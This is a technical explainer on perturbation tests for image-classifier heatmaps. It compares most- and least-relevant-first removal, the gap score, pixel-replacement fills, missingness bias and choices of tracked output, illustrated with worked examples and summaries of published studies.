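A heatmap can be read as showing that the top regions were needed or that the rest could be spared, so the choice of test has to depend on the heatmap's intended use, as Shanklin and colleagues argue. A developer has reason to prefer MoRF for finding which feature a wrong prediction depended on, and LeRF for finding which parts of an image the network can spare so that they can be discarded.

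In the four-region example from the previous section, LeRF removes the regions in the order D, C, B, A for the heatmap that ranks them A, B, C, D. The scores are 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.10, which give an AUC of 0.646 and an AOPC of 0.254. The same heatmap's AUC under MoRF was 0.40. The gap between the two curves is the LeRF AUC minus the MoRF AUC, here 0.246, and a wider gap is better.

| Heatmap's ranking | MoRF AUC | LeRF AUC | Gap |
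|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 0.400 | 0.646 | 0.246 |
| BADC | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.150 |
| ACDB | 0.450 | 0.582 | 0.132 |
| CADB | 0.520 | 0.522 | 0.002 |

The rankings BADC and ACDB tie under MoRF. LeRF separates them because ACDB ranks B, the second most important region, last, so LeRF removes it first. For the arbitrary order CADB, the gap between the MoRF and LeRF curves is almost zero. Reversing a random order gives another random order, so the two curves coincide on average for random rankings.

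A LeRF run that removes the whole image produces the same images, in reverse order, as an insertion run that starts from the fully overwritten image. This is why the insertion score for ABCD was also 0.65.

### Heatmaps with negative values

LRP, integrated gradients and gradient times input (each pixel's gradient multiplied by its value) produce signed heatmaps. An experimenter can sort such a heatmap by value or by magnitude, and the choice changes which pixels LeRF removes first.

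If pixels are sorted by signed relevance, LeRF first removes the strongest evidence against the class, so the score should rise above its original value. Sorting by magnitude makes LeRF start with neutral pixels, so the score should barely change at first. With this ordering, MoRF removes strong evidence both for and against the class early on, and the effects partly cancel.

Suppose a logit is the sum of contributions from four regions, +4, +1, 0 and −3, and removing a region sets its contribution to zero. With all four regions intact, the logit is 2.

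| Sorting | MoRF curve | LeRF curve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By value | 2, −2, −3, −3, 0 | 2, 5, 5, 4, 0 | 4.4 |
| By magnitude | 2, −2, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 1, 4, 0 | 1.6 |

Sorting by value does much better here because the signs are correct and removal has no side effects. On real networks the result can go the other way. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, used the area between the two curves as their measure of faithfulness. They set pixels to zero and tracked logits, first on ordinary networks and then on networks whose training images had included randomly masked pixels. For integrated gradients, the areas were:

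| Dataset | Training | Sorted by value | Sorted by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 (photographs of food) | Ordinary | 11.6 | 22.6 |
| Food101 | With masked pixels | 67.7 | 29.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 14.0 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | With masked pixels | 59.6 | 34.9 |

Ordering pixels by magnitude works better on the ordinary networks, and ordering them by value works better on those trained with masked pixels. The LeRF curves suggest why. On the ordinary networks, the logit fell from the start, even while the experimenters were masking pixels with negative relevance. On the networks trained with masked pixels, it first rose, as expected when evidence against the class is removed. Brocki and Chung hypothesise that the disturbance caused by masking hid this rise on the ordinary networks. If so, a signed heatmap can score badly under LeRF even though its signs are right.

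Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, also found that using magnitude helped on an ordinary network. Taking absolute values raised the gap from 0.05 to 0.19 for gradient times input, but only from 0.23 to 0.24 for integrated gradients.

How an experimenter records the change can also favour one kind of heatmap. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, remove the least relevant pixels first and plot the absolute fractional change in the output, where lower is better. In the additive example, sorting by value raises the logit from 2 to 5 at the first step, while sorting by magnitude leaves it unchanged. The 150% change counts as a bad result for sorting by value, although the heatmap was right about the region.

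Their own method, FullGrad, combines pixel gradients with contributions from the network's bias terms and discards the signs. When they kept the signs, FullGrad did much better at turning an 8 into a 3 by removing evidence for the 8, but worse on the perturbation tests. They advise choosing how to process the heatmap according to the test that matters for the application.

Sorting pixels by value helps methods with accurate signs when the network is robust to the removal. Sorting by magnitude tends to help the same methods when the network isn't robust, or when any change in the score counts as an error. Methods without negative values, such as gradient sensitivity, give the same order either way.

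### An experiment in which the ranking reversed

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, ran both orders on the same heatmaps. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, reaching 86% accuracy, and used all 10,000 test images. They compared four heatmap methods and a control:

- gradient sensitivity;
- gradient times input, which is equivalent to LRP with the ε rule on this network;
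- deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that gives only positive relevance;
- SHAP, in a version for deep networks, which estimates each pixel's average contribution when pixels join the image in different orders;
- a Sobel edge filter.

They removed one pixel at a time for up to 100 steps, about 10% of a 32-by-32-pixel image. Each pixel is 0.1% of the image, close to the 0.16% that a 9-by-9 patch covers in a larger photograph. They replaced the pixels with either the dataset mean or random colours and tracked the probability of the predicted class. For the baseline, they averaged the results of 100 random orders.

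Under MoRF, gradient times input came first when removed pixels were replaced with the mean, and SHAP came first when they were replaced with random colours. The edge filter ranked low. Under LeRF, the edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition ranked best with both replacement values, SHAP came third, and gradient times input came last. This isn't an exact reversal, because SHAP led under MoRF with random colours but wasn't last under LeRF. An experimenter who ran only LeRF would have ranked the edge filter, which ignores the network, above gradient times input and SHAP.

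Tomsett and colleagues give two explanations. First, the edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition give low relevance to large uniform patches such as sky, and replacing those with the dataset mean removes little that could identify the object. Second, replacing all the pixels along an edge with the mean changes the edge's contrast without erasing it, which worsens both methods' scores under MoRF. Random colours break up edges more thoroughly, and both methods scored better under MoRF with random colours than with the mean.

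The other explanation involves the negative relevance values that gradient times input and SHAP produce. The experiment sorted pixels by value, so LeRF began with those that supposedly counted against the class. Both methods did worse than random removal. But the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the test images, so the probability had almost no room to rise on those images.

In a two-class softmax at a probability of 0.99, removing counter-evidence worth 2 logits raises the probability by less than 0.01, while removal damage worth 2 logits lowers it by 0.06. At a probability of 0.80, removing the same counter-evidence raises it by 0.17. When the model is highly confident about an image, a signed heatmap therefore gets almost no credit for correctly identifying counter-evidence but is still penalized for any damage the removal causes.

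The paper checks this explanation on the 1,600 images for which the network was at most 80% confident. On these images, the methods with negative relevance beat random removal under LeRF. This supports the explanation, although low-confidence images may differ in other ways too. Tracking logits or sorting by magnitude would test the explanation more directly, because neither depends on the probability having room to rise.

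The experiment covers one network and one dataset of very small images, and the paper presents it as an illustration that such scores can be inconsistent, not that they always are. The paper's statistics on agreement between individual images also suggest that the rankings are unreliable.

### The case for LeRF

The main argument for LeRF is that it penalises heatmaps for artefacts created by removing pixels. Under MoRF, a faster fall in the score counts as a better result, so a heatmap whose top pixels are scattered can do well simply because their removal covers the image with specks. Under LeRF, any fall caused by this damage counts against the heatmap.

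Srinivas and Fleuret adopted LeRF for this reason. For several heatmap methods, they found that replacing the most relevant pixels with black changed an ImageNet network's output about as much as replacing random pixels did. They attribute this to the many separate artefacts that random removal creates, which easily confuse the network. They argue that removing the least relevant pixels first "partially decouples" the artefacts from the loss of relevant pixels. In their LeRF test, removing pixels in the order given by FullGrad changed the output least.

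Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, followed them in using LeRF. Their method, PruneGrad, switches off the neurons that contribute least to a given prediction and takes the gradient of the remaining network. They describe LeRF as a test of specificity, meaning whether low-scoring pixels really are unimportant. PruneGrad did best on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of bird photographs. They say this agrees with the idea behind the method, since pruning discards unimportant features.

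Both papers thus chose the removal order under which their own method came first. This makes their rankings weaker evidence, though it doesn't refute the argument about artefacts. Besides LeRF, both papers used a test that removes the most relevant pixels and retrains the network, and Khakzar and colleagues say explicitly that the two tests examine different things.

### Why LeRF is not enough alone

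The edge filter's success shows most clearly that a heatmap can do well under LeRF without using any information about the network. It can do this by giving the lowest relevance to pixels that removal hardly changes, such as those in a patch already close to the replacement colour.

A short LeRF run also can't test how a heatmap orders the most relevant regions. In the four-region example, the rankings ABCD and BACD both remove D and then C, so their curves are identical for the first two steps. They can differ only at the third step, when ABCD removes B and BACD removes A. In a photograph with a small object and a large background, reaching the most relevant regions may require removing most of the image.

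Long runs bring back the problem that LeRF was meant to reduce. Under LeRF, a good heatmap keeps the score high while the image loses more and more content, so much of the AUC comes from heavily damaged images. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) measured this for insertion, which produces the same images as LeRF in reverse order when both use the same replacement value. It measured how unusual each image was for the network by the distance to the nearest known example in the network's internal features. 80% of the insertion score came from strongly off-distribution images, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were not off-distribution.

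They also found that insertion ranked the heatmap methods more consistently than deletion when the replacement value changed, but they don't take this as a sign that insertion is the better test. Insertion starts from an image that is already off-distribution, so it favours whichever method gets the network out of that state in the fewest steps, whatever the replacement value. Tomsett and colleagues' LeRF ranking was also the same for both replacement values, and it placed an edge filter among the top methods. Their runs stopped at about 10% of the image, so the cause may be different, but in both cases the ranking's consistency is poor evidence that it is valid.

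### The gap as a single score

Using the gap avoids having to choose one order. Samek and colleagues defined it in their appendix as the area between perturbation curves. Blücher and colleagues call it the symmetric relevance gain, because it adds up how far each curve departs from the random baseline. If R is the AUC for random removal, then

gap = (R − AUC under MoRF) + (AUC under LeRF − R)

and R cancels. In the four-region example R is 0.522, and ABCD gains 0.122 under MoRF and 0.124 under LeRF.

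Another reason Blücher and colleagues give for adding the two gains is that, for a score between 0 and 1, their limits always sum to 1. The MoRF gain can't exceed R, and the LeRF gain can't exceed 1 − R. If the replacement value is so disruptive that even random removal quickly destroys the score, R is low and MoRF has little room to separate good heatmaps from bad ones. If the replacement is gentle, R is high and LeRF has little room. In their experiments, the gap ranked methods more consistently across replacement values than either order did alone. Picard and colleagues tested more methods and other replacement values, and still found rankings that depended on the replacement.

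Even the best possible heatmap can have a gap well below that upper limit of 1. ABCD reaches the best possible score at every step in both directions, and its gap is only 0.246.

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) also computes the gap for language models, perturbing at most 20% of the input and estimating the random baseline from two independent random orders. Stopping early also changes the gap. For ABCD, it is 0.293 after two steps and 0.246 after all four, so an author who reports a gap needs to report where the run stopped.

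The gap between the two AUCs doesn't show which end of the ranking produced it. A heatmap that identifies the crucial regions but orders the rest at random can have the same gap as one that identifies the background perfectly but ranks the object's pixels poorly. Reporting both AUCs alongside the gap distinguishes these cases and requires no extra computation, since the experimenter has already calculated them.

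The gap also depends on the quality of the network's score and of the removal, as well as the heatmap's quality. Samek and colleagues acknowledge this, and they used the gap to compare four ways of replacing pixels while keeping the heatmap method fixed. A gap of 0.3 in one paper and 0.2 in another is therefore weak evidence about which heatmap method is better unless both papers used the same network, images and replacement value.

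The side effects of removal cancel only if they don't depend on which regions are removed. In that case, overwriting k regions lowers the score by an extra amount c_k, so the MoRF and LeRF curves both drop by c_k at step k and the gap between them stays the same. In practice, the extra drop depends on the shape of the removed area, because scattered pixels create more artificial edges than a solid block of the same size. A heatmap that ranks scattered pixels highest and solid blocks lowest can get a steeper MoRF curve and a flatter LeRF curve from shape alone, which widens the gap.

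## Choosing what replaces the removed pixels

Artificial edges appear where the replaced region meets the rest of the image, and their strength depends on the replacement value, or fill. An ideal fill would remove all the information in a region and add none. No fill does both for an ordinary convolutional network, because the network needs a value at every pixel and processes every value as part of the image.

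Write m for a mask that is 1 on the removed pixels and 0 elsewhere, and v for the fill. The damaged image is

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · v

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The fill v can be a constant, noise, a blurred copy of x or content painted by another network.

### What each fill removes and adds

| Fill | What survives of the region | What it adds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Parts that were already dark | Hard edges, dark shapes | Negligible |
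| Dataset mean | Faint edges, if it covers only a thin strip | Flat grey patches | Negligible |
| Uniform random colours | Almost nothing | Speckle or bright patches | Repeated runs |
| Blur | Coarse colours and shapes | Little | One blurred copy per image |
| Patch from another training image | Almost nothing | Real content of another class | Repeated runs |
| Telea inpainting | Colours that continue from the surroundings | Smears in large holes | A short computation per damaged image |
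| Diffusion inpainting | Whatever the surroundings imply | Realistic invented content | Many passes through a second network |

Replacing pixels with the dataset mean works poorly along edges. Suppose a dark roof with a brightness of 0.2 meets a bright sky at 0.8, a step of 0.6, and the dataset mean is 0.45. Overwriting a thin strip of sky beside the roof with the mean leaves the roof's outline visible at lower contrast, with a step of 0.25 at the old edge and a new step of 0.35 a few pixels away.

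"Mean" can also refer to different averages. The heatmap method LIME fills each superpixel with that superpixel's own mean colour, which is in effect a crude blur. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes a network that classified a picture as "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. Filling every superpixel but one with its own mean colour lowered the probability to 77%, whereas filling them with black lowered it to 9%.

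They then tested eight fills on 100 ImageNet pictures, each divided into 5 to 40 superpixels. The superpixel's own mean changed the probability least, and its difference from the other fills grew as the superpixels got smaller and more uniform. Six fixed colours and random colours behaved much alike. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses another average, the mean of each colour channel in the network's normalised input. Readers therefore need to know which mean a report's "mean fill" refers to.

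Blurring may not remove enough information. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blurred whole ImageNet pictures with a 21-pixel-wide window and found that a person could still roughly tell the classes apart. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on a variant of integrated gradients, uses a blurred copy for both deletion and insertion, averaging over a window about a tenth of the image's shorter side. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, that window is 23 pixels wide, close to the 21 pixels that left the classes roughly recognisable.

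### Marginal and conditional fills

The remaining fills draw their content from a probability distribution. Let x_K be the pixels the experimenter keeps and X_M the missing ones. The score for the incomplete image is then an average over possible fills drawn from a distribution q:

f(x_K) = average of f(x_K, X_M), with X_M drawn from q

The marginal distribution, q = p(X_M), describes what appears in the removed area across all images, regardless of the rest of this image. Pasting in the same area from a random training image samples from it. The conditional distribution, q = p(X_M | x_K), describes what could plausibly appear there given the pixels that remain. Inpainting methods try to approximate it.

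The conditional version has a clean mathematical justification. If the network's output is the true probability of class c, averaging over conditional fills gives exactly the probability of c given the visible pixels:

p(c | x_K) = Σ p(c | x_K, x_M) · p(x_M | x_K), summed over all possible x_M

But the conditional average can be the wrong quantity for testing a heatmap. Suppose a network gives "dog" a score of 0.9 when a dog's face is visible and 0.3 when something else is in its place. If the face is removed and the body kept, perhaps 95% of plausible completions contain a dog's face, so the conditional average is 0.95 · 0.9 + 0.05 · 0.3 = 0.87. Among random training patches, perhaps 1% show a dog's face, so the marginal average is about 0.31. The network relies on the face, but its score drops substantially only with the marginal fill.

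The drawback of the marginal fill is that it produces unnatural images. If a patch showing a keyboard replaces a dog's head, the result is unlike anything in the training set, and the patch adds evidence for "keyboard". Averaging over many draws dilutes the evidence for any one foreign class, but every composite is still unnatural, and the computation grows with the number of draws.

Blücher and colleagues class the dataset mean as a marginal fill too, since it ignores the rest of the image. They count three of their fills as conditional:

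- a constant colour sampled from the colours in the image itself, which they call the histogram fill;
- Telea's method, a classical algorithm that extends the surrounding pixel values into the hole;
- a diffusion model, which generates new content to match the surroundings.

The first two options only loosely resemble the true conditional distribution. Noisy linear imputation is a similar option that also needs little computation. It estimates missing pixels from their neighbours and adds noise.

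### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues blacked out random squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and gave the images to a ResNet-50. When half of each image was blacked out, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", because the network was classifying the pattern of black squares. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

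Removing the least salient squares first still produced the bias, so the loss of important content can't explain it. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the network's new answers had little to do with the original class. Filling the squares with the dataset mean, one random colour per image or a random colour per pixel gave similar results. Blur reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

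The choice of replacement pixels can ruin a perturbation test. Jain and colleagues made LIME heatmaps for a ResNet-50, removed the highest-ranked squares and counted how many predictions stayed the same. They compared the network's own heatmaps with those of an identical network trained from a different random start, those of a vision transformer, and random ones. All four kinds changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test did not distinguish the network's own heatmaps from random ones.

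A vision transformer needs no fill, because an experimenter can drop the removed patches entirely. The model turns each image patch into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position, and its later layers accept any number of tokens. When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens this way, the transformer's own heatmaps performed best, followed by those of a transformer trained from a different start. The ResNet's heatmaps and the random ones changed few predictions. Part of the improvement comes from the architecture, since the transformer also showed much less bias than the ResNet when they blacked out patches instead.

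The usual measure of the bias compares class frequencies. If p_c is the share of intact images that the network assigns to class c, and q_c is the share after random removal, then

bias = Σ_c q_c · ln(q_c / p_c)

Suppose a network classifies half of a set of brain scans as "tumour" and half as "healthy", and after random pixel removal classifies 90% as "healthy". The bias is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. A bias of zero means only that the class frequencies match. If equal numbers of scans switch in each direction, the bias stays at zero even though individual predictions are wrong.

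Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show that blacking out irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed a transformer's answer from "tumour" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. So a transformer can still be affected by this problem when the experimenter fills its patches instead of dropping them. Filling with the mean instead of black had inconsistent effects across their datasets.

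Their remedy, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and corrects its logits z with a linear formula, Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction for a damaged input matches the network's prediction for the intact one. This often reduced the bias as much as retraining did, or more, with far less computation.

The correction causes a problem in a perturbation test, though, because the heatmap explains the original network and the corrected network is a different function. The fitting also rewards the original answer even when random removal has destroyed the evidence for it, which could flatten a curve that should fall. Sridhar and colleagues designed MCal for methods that produce heatmaps by removing features, where a heatmap made from the corrected network at least explains that network.

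### Measuring how much a fill disturbs the network

Blücher and colleagues compare fills using a reliability score that doesn't depend on how natural the fills look to a person. They remove pixels at random, so they need no heatmap, and the score is the AUC computed from the probability of the originally predicted class. The score is high when this probability declines slowly, which they take to mean that the network can still use what remains of the image.

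Pixel-flipping tests track the probability of the original class because the network's highest probability for any class is a poor guide to the effect of removing pixels. As more squares of a dog photo turn black, the network may become very confident that the image shows a checkerboard. Its highest probability then rises again, while the probability of "dog" keeps falling.

They varied four parts of the setup and measured how far the reliability score moved:

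| Choice | Spread in the reliability score |
|---|---|
| Fill | 0.188 |
| Number of regions | 0.074 |
| Model | 0.055 |
| Shape of regions | 0.037 |

The choice of fill has the largest effect, by a factor of two and a half. The effects are measured as interquartile ranges, which depend on the options included. The range for the model comes from only five combinations of the other settings.

Diffusion inpainting had the highest reliability score on both ResNet-50 networks tested. Patches from training images did badly, although their pixels came from real photographs, because the pasted content didn't match the rest of the picture.

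However, a fill can score highly either because it disturbs the network very little or because it fails to remove the information. A "fill" that left every pixel unchanged would get the best score, f(x). Filling superpixels with their own mean colour would also score well on pictures like Sokol and Flach's dog, because it too would fail to remove the information. The score therefore measures how well a fill preserves the original class, which depends only partly on its reliability.

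One result partly answers this objection for diffusion. On a vision transformer, diffusion inpainting and dropping tokens gave similar curves and similar internal features. Dropping a token can't redraw anything, so redrawing probably did not inflate the diffusion score by much in that experiment. But the comparison used random removal, which leaves pieces of the object all over the image. It doesn't cover a MoRF run, which removes the informative parts together.

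### The same grey patch on two networks

The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture but were trained differently. One is the standard version from the torchvision library. The other, from the timm library, was trained with a newer recipe from *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021), which raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to as much as 80.4%. Grey patches in the dataset's mean colour quickly lowered the standard network's score, but the timm network still confidently predicted the right class when much of the image was grey.

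Blücher and colleagues attribute the difference to data augmentation, the random alteration of training images. They suggest that the timm network learned to ignore flat, uninformative patches. Two parts of the training recipe are likely causes. First, random distortions such as rotation leave empty strips at the border, which timm can fill with the dataset mean. The network would then have seen many flat grey areas with hard edges, always in images labelled correctly for the rest of their content. Second, the recipe uses CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. Wightman and colleagues train the network to recognise both classes in the result, so it has also been trained on images with abrupt rectangular boundaries.

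The three main versions of the recipe do not include random erasing, which blanks out rectangles during training, so it does not explain how networks trained with them respond to grey patches. Border strips and CutMix are plausible but unconfirmed causes, because neither paper compared the responses of networks trained with and without each ingredient.

Whether a damaged image is off-distribution therefore depends on the network's training as well as on the image. A person could not have predicted which network the grey patches would harm just by looking at them. A paper that reports a score for "ResNet-50" needs to name the exact weights, because the same fill can affect one set of weights much more than another.

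### Region size and shape

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so one can guess a missing pixel quite accurately from those around it. Removing single pixels far apart therefore takes away little information but disturbs the image a lot. One percent of a 224 by 224 image is about 502 pixels. If they are isolated, they have 2,008 sides touching original content, while a 22 by 22 block covering almost the same area has 88.

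Squares are the simplest larger region, but they cut across objects. The SLIC algorithm forms superpixels by grouping pixels that are close together and similar in colour, so their borders follow some of the edges in the image. Segment Anything, a large segmentation network, outlines whole objects or their parts.

The best region size depends on the fill. Blücher and colleagues found that filling with the mean, the histogram colour or training patches gave higher reliability scores with large regions, since small ones produced more missingness bias. Telea and diffusion inpainting did better with small regions, where the surrounding pixels determine more of the fill. Jain and colleagues found missingness bias with black squares from 14 to 56 pixels wide, though less with very large ones. They also found it when they blacked out SLIC superpixels.

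Large regions make the test coarser. With 25 equal squares, each about 45 pixels wide, the test can't distinguish a heatmap that marks a dog's eye from one that marks the whole head if both rank the squares in the same order.

Following objects' outlines also has a drawback, because the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If a giraffe's exact outline is filled with grey, the picture still shows a giraffe's silhouette. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* calls this mask leakage and reports that it strongly affects perturbation results. Blücher and colleagues found that Segment Anything regions raised the reliability score of all three simple fills, which they connect with leakage. The higher scores are therefore partly a sign that removal failed. Irregular regions lowered the score for Telea and diffusion inpainting, because the new content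 was harder to fit into its surroundings. Blücher and colleagues conclude that the outlines generally don't justify the computation they require.

### Rankings across forty setups

To see how these choices affect the ranking of heatmap methods, Blücher and colleagues tested all 40 combinations of five fills, four numbers of regions (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and the two ResNet-50s. They examined the vision transformer separately. On 100 random ImageNet images, they ranked gradient sensitivity, integrated gradients, gradient times input, LRP and a random order, along with versions of the first two averaged over noisy copies of the image.

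The 40 setups produced 17 different rankings under MoRF and 23 under LeRF. Four of the results for three well-known methods show how far they can diverge:

| Place | Training patch, MoRF | Training patch, LeRF | Diffusion, MoRF | Diffusion, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Gradient sensitivity | Gradient sensitivity | LRP |
| 3 | Gradient sensitivity | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Gradient sensitivity |

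LRP ranks above gradient sensitivity in every column. The contradiction comes only from integrated gradients, which ranks first in two columns and last in the other two. An author could therefore make integrated gradients look best or worst by choosing the setup.

MoRF rankings agreed with one another when the reliability score was high, while LeRF rankings agreed most at medium scores. At low scores, the random order beat established methods under both MoRF and LeRF. The differences between methods grew with the reliability score under MoRF (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank under LeRF (−0.92). These trends fit the limits on the two gains from the previous section.

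The combined score, which is the gap between the two curves, reduced the number of rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less across the 40 setups. The variance of LRP's gain was 0.0110 under MoRF and 0.0128 under LeRF, but 0.0005 under the combined score, where the standard deviation was about a fifth as large.

One equation in the January 2024 preprint wrongly labels a high MoRF area and a low LeRF area as better. A figure in the same preprint correctly shows that a low MoRF area and a high LeRF area are better. This matches the preprint's definition of MoRF gain, which rises as the MoRF area falls.

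The agreement rules out one kind of error in the ranking. If the order of the methods had come from a peculiarity of grey patches, it should have changed with diffusion inpainting, which has quite different side effects. A test with only one replacement method can't provide this evidence.

This agreement is weaker evidence than 40 independent confirmations would be, because all the setups share the same 100 images, two networks of one architecture and the same pooling of pixel values within regions. An error common to all of them, possibly an advantage for heatmaps with compact top regions, would make them agree on a wrong ranking. The numbers are also steady partly because the random baseline cancels out of the combined score. Picard and colleagues did not find the same agreement when they tested other fills.

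The choice of fill still affects the scores in Blücher and colleagues' final comparison, which uses Telea inpainting and 25 regions. Shapley values, the quantity that SHAP estimates, scored 0.47 when computed with Telea inpainting as well, but 0.40 when computed with mean fill. LRP scored 0.35, gradient sensitivity 0.25 and integrated gradients 0.23. Part of the lead of Shapley values thus comes from using the same fill in the heatmap and in the test, but they still lead when the fills differ.

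### Generative fills and the redrawn object

A diffusion inpainter fills the hole with noise, then removes the noise in many small steps. At each step, the program puts back the known pixels around the hole, with a matching amount of noise added, so that the new content fits them. The result can look like an ordinary photograph, without hard edges or grey shapes.

The inpainter may redraw the object the experimenter wanted to remove. Given a dog's body without a head, the most plausible completion is a dog's head. The score then stays high, and a heatmap that correctly ranked the head first gets a poor MoRF result. This error varies between heatmaps, because the inpainter has more clues for restoring a small, decisive detail than for restoring a whole object.

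One response is to use an inpainter trained only on images without the object. Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, worked with microscope images of lymph nodes and trained a diffusion model only on healthy tissue. When the model repaints a region that a heatmap marked as cancerous, it should produce healthy tissue even beside a tumour. They report that the test's precision in predicting how well heatmap methods perform rose from 42% with traditional fills to 71% with this model.

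This works because "cancer" means the presence of something healthy tissue lacks. Most ImageNet classes have no equivalent of healthy tissue. An inpainter trained on images without dogs would still have to fill the removed region with something, perhaps a wolf's head.

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, instead specify what the inpainter should paint. They find the class that the network ranks second for the intact image and give its name as a text prompt to Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, which repaints the 10% to 50% of the image that is most relevant according to the heatmap. The heatmap gets credit only if the network's prediction changes to that second class. A change to any other class, such as from "dog" to "jigsaw puzzle", does not count.

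They judged each fill by how clearly it separated real heatmap methods from a random ranking. They rescaled the methods' areas to run from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between the average and the random ranking:

| Fill | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet (cats and dogs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Channel mean | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Prompted inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

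Inpainting's lead over blur was small on ResNet-50 and large on AlexNet. On a vision transformer, inpainting did about as well as blur and the mean. The choice of fill also changed the ranking of methods on the convolutional networks. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, ranked first with the older fills, while Grad-CAM or FullGrad did best with inpainting. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad had benefited from the older fills because its top pixels are scattered.

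The new test may have the opposite bias, toward heatmaps that mark a compact area. Stable Diffusion handles scattered single pixels badly, so the test first pools the heatmap into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Even so, a compact area gives the generator more room to paint a convincing animal than scattered patches do. Part of the difference from the random ranking could therefore reflect how easy the marked area is to repaint convincingly, rather than whether the network used it. The prompt also changes what the test measures. Repainting removes some evidence for the first class and adds evidence for the second, so a changed answer doesn't show which of the two caused it.

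Another scoring step uses the heatmap method under test. When the network's answer changes as intended, this step computes a new heatmap for the second class and weights the result by how much of the heatmap's top area lies in the repainted region or was already relevant to that class. The weighting is meant to confirm that the repainting caused the change. But a method that draws nearly the same map for every class, as an edge filter does, could get a high weight even if its maps don't depend on the network at all.

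In a user study, 22 participants mostly preferred the heatmaps that the inpainting test ranked first. This is evidence that those heatmaps look plausible to people, but it does not show that they faithfully reflect how the model makes its predictions.

The method only works if the generator can produce recognisable images of the second class. To check this, 20 images were generated per class, and a class was kept if the classifier recognised at least half of them. This left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for ResNet-50 and VGG. Replacement stops at 50% of the image because beyond that the generator often just adds another object. Inpainting is also slow, which makes large datasets difficult to test. Blücher and colleagues likewise take computation into account. They consider diffusion the trustworthy choice when MoRF is used alone, and recommend the combined score with a faster fill such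 as Telea's for those who lack the computing power for diffusion.

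## Comparing scores across images, classes, models and kinds of data

Two AOPC values are easy to compare when they come from the same network, images and removal procedure. Otherwise they may not be on the same scale, because the drop in output depends on the output for the intact input, how the network combines evidence and what it detects in the damaged input.

### Which output to track

A class's softmax probability can fall because a rival class's logit rises, and it can stay the same when both logits fall by the same amount. Suppose a linear classifier has two classes, A and B, and the image has two regions. Region 1 adds 5 to both logits, region 2 adds 3 to A's logit only, and B's logit includes a constant 1. Removing region 1 lowers both logits by 5, so the softmax probabilities don't change.

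| Region removed | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 0.88 | A |
| Region 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | A |
| Region 2 | 5 | 6 | 0.27 | B |

Region 1 contributes most to A's logit, but removing it changes neither the probability nor the answer. A heatmap should rank region 1 first if it explains A's logit, and region 2 first if it explains A's probability. The target score should therefore be the output that the heatmap explains, which for LRP is usually the logit.

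Accuracy has the same problem as probability, because the predicted class depends on the scores of all classes. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that pixel-flipping can fail even on a linear model if the experimenter tracks accuracy, and recommends tracking the score of the explained class instead.

Logits aren't affected by other classes' scores, but they have no fixed range. Adding 100 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, so a logit of 12 in one network can't be compared with a logit of 12 in another. To make curves comparable, Brocki and Chung divide each image's logits by the logit for the intact image before averaging. Every curve then starts at 1, but the method fails when the intact image's logit is close to zero. A fall of 2 counts as 0.2 if the logit started at 10 and as 4 if it started at 0.5.

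Probabilities have a fixed range, but they flatten out near 0 and 1, as they did for the confident CIFAR-10 images. In a two-class softmax, cutting a class's lead by 4 logits lowers its probability from 0.9997 to 0.98 if the lead was 8 logits, but from 0.88 to 0.12 if it was 2. Over a complete run, though, the probability can fall further for a confident image, so a dataset's mean AOPC depends mostly on the images the network was sure about.

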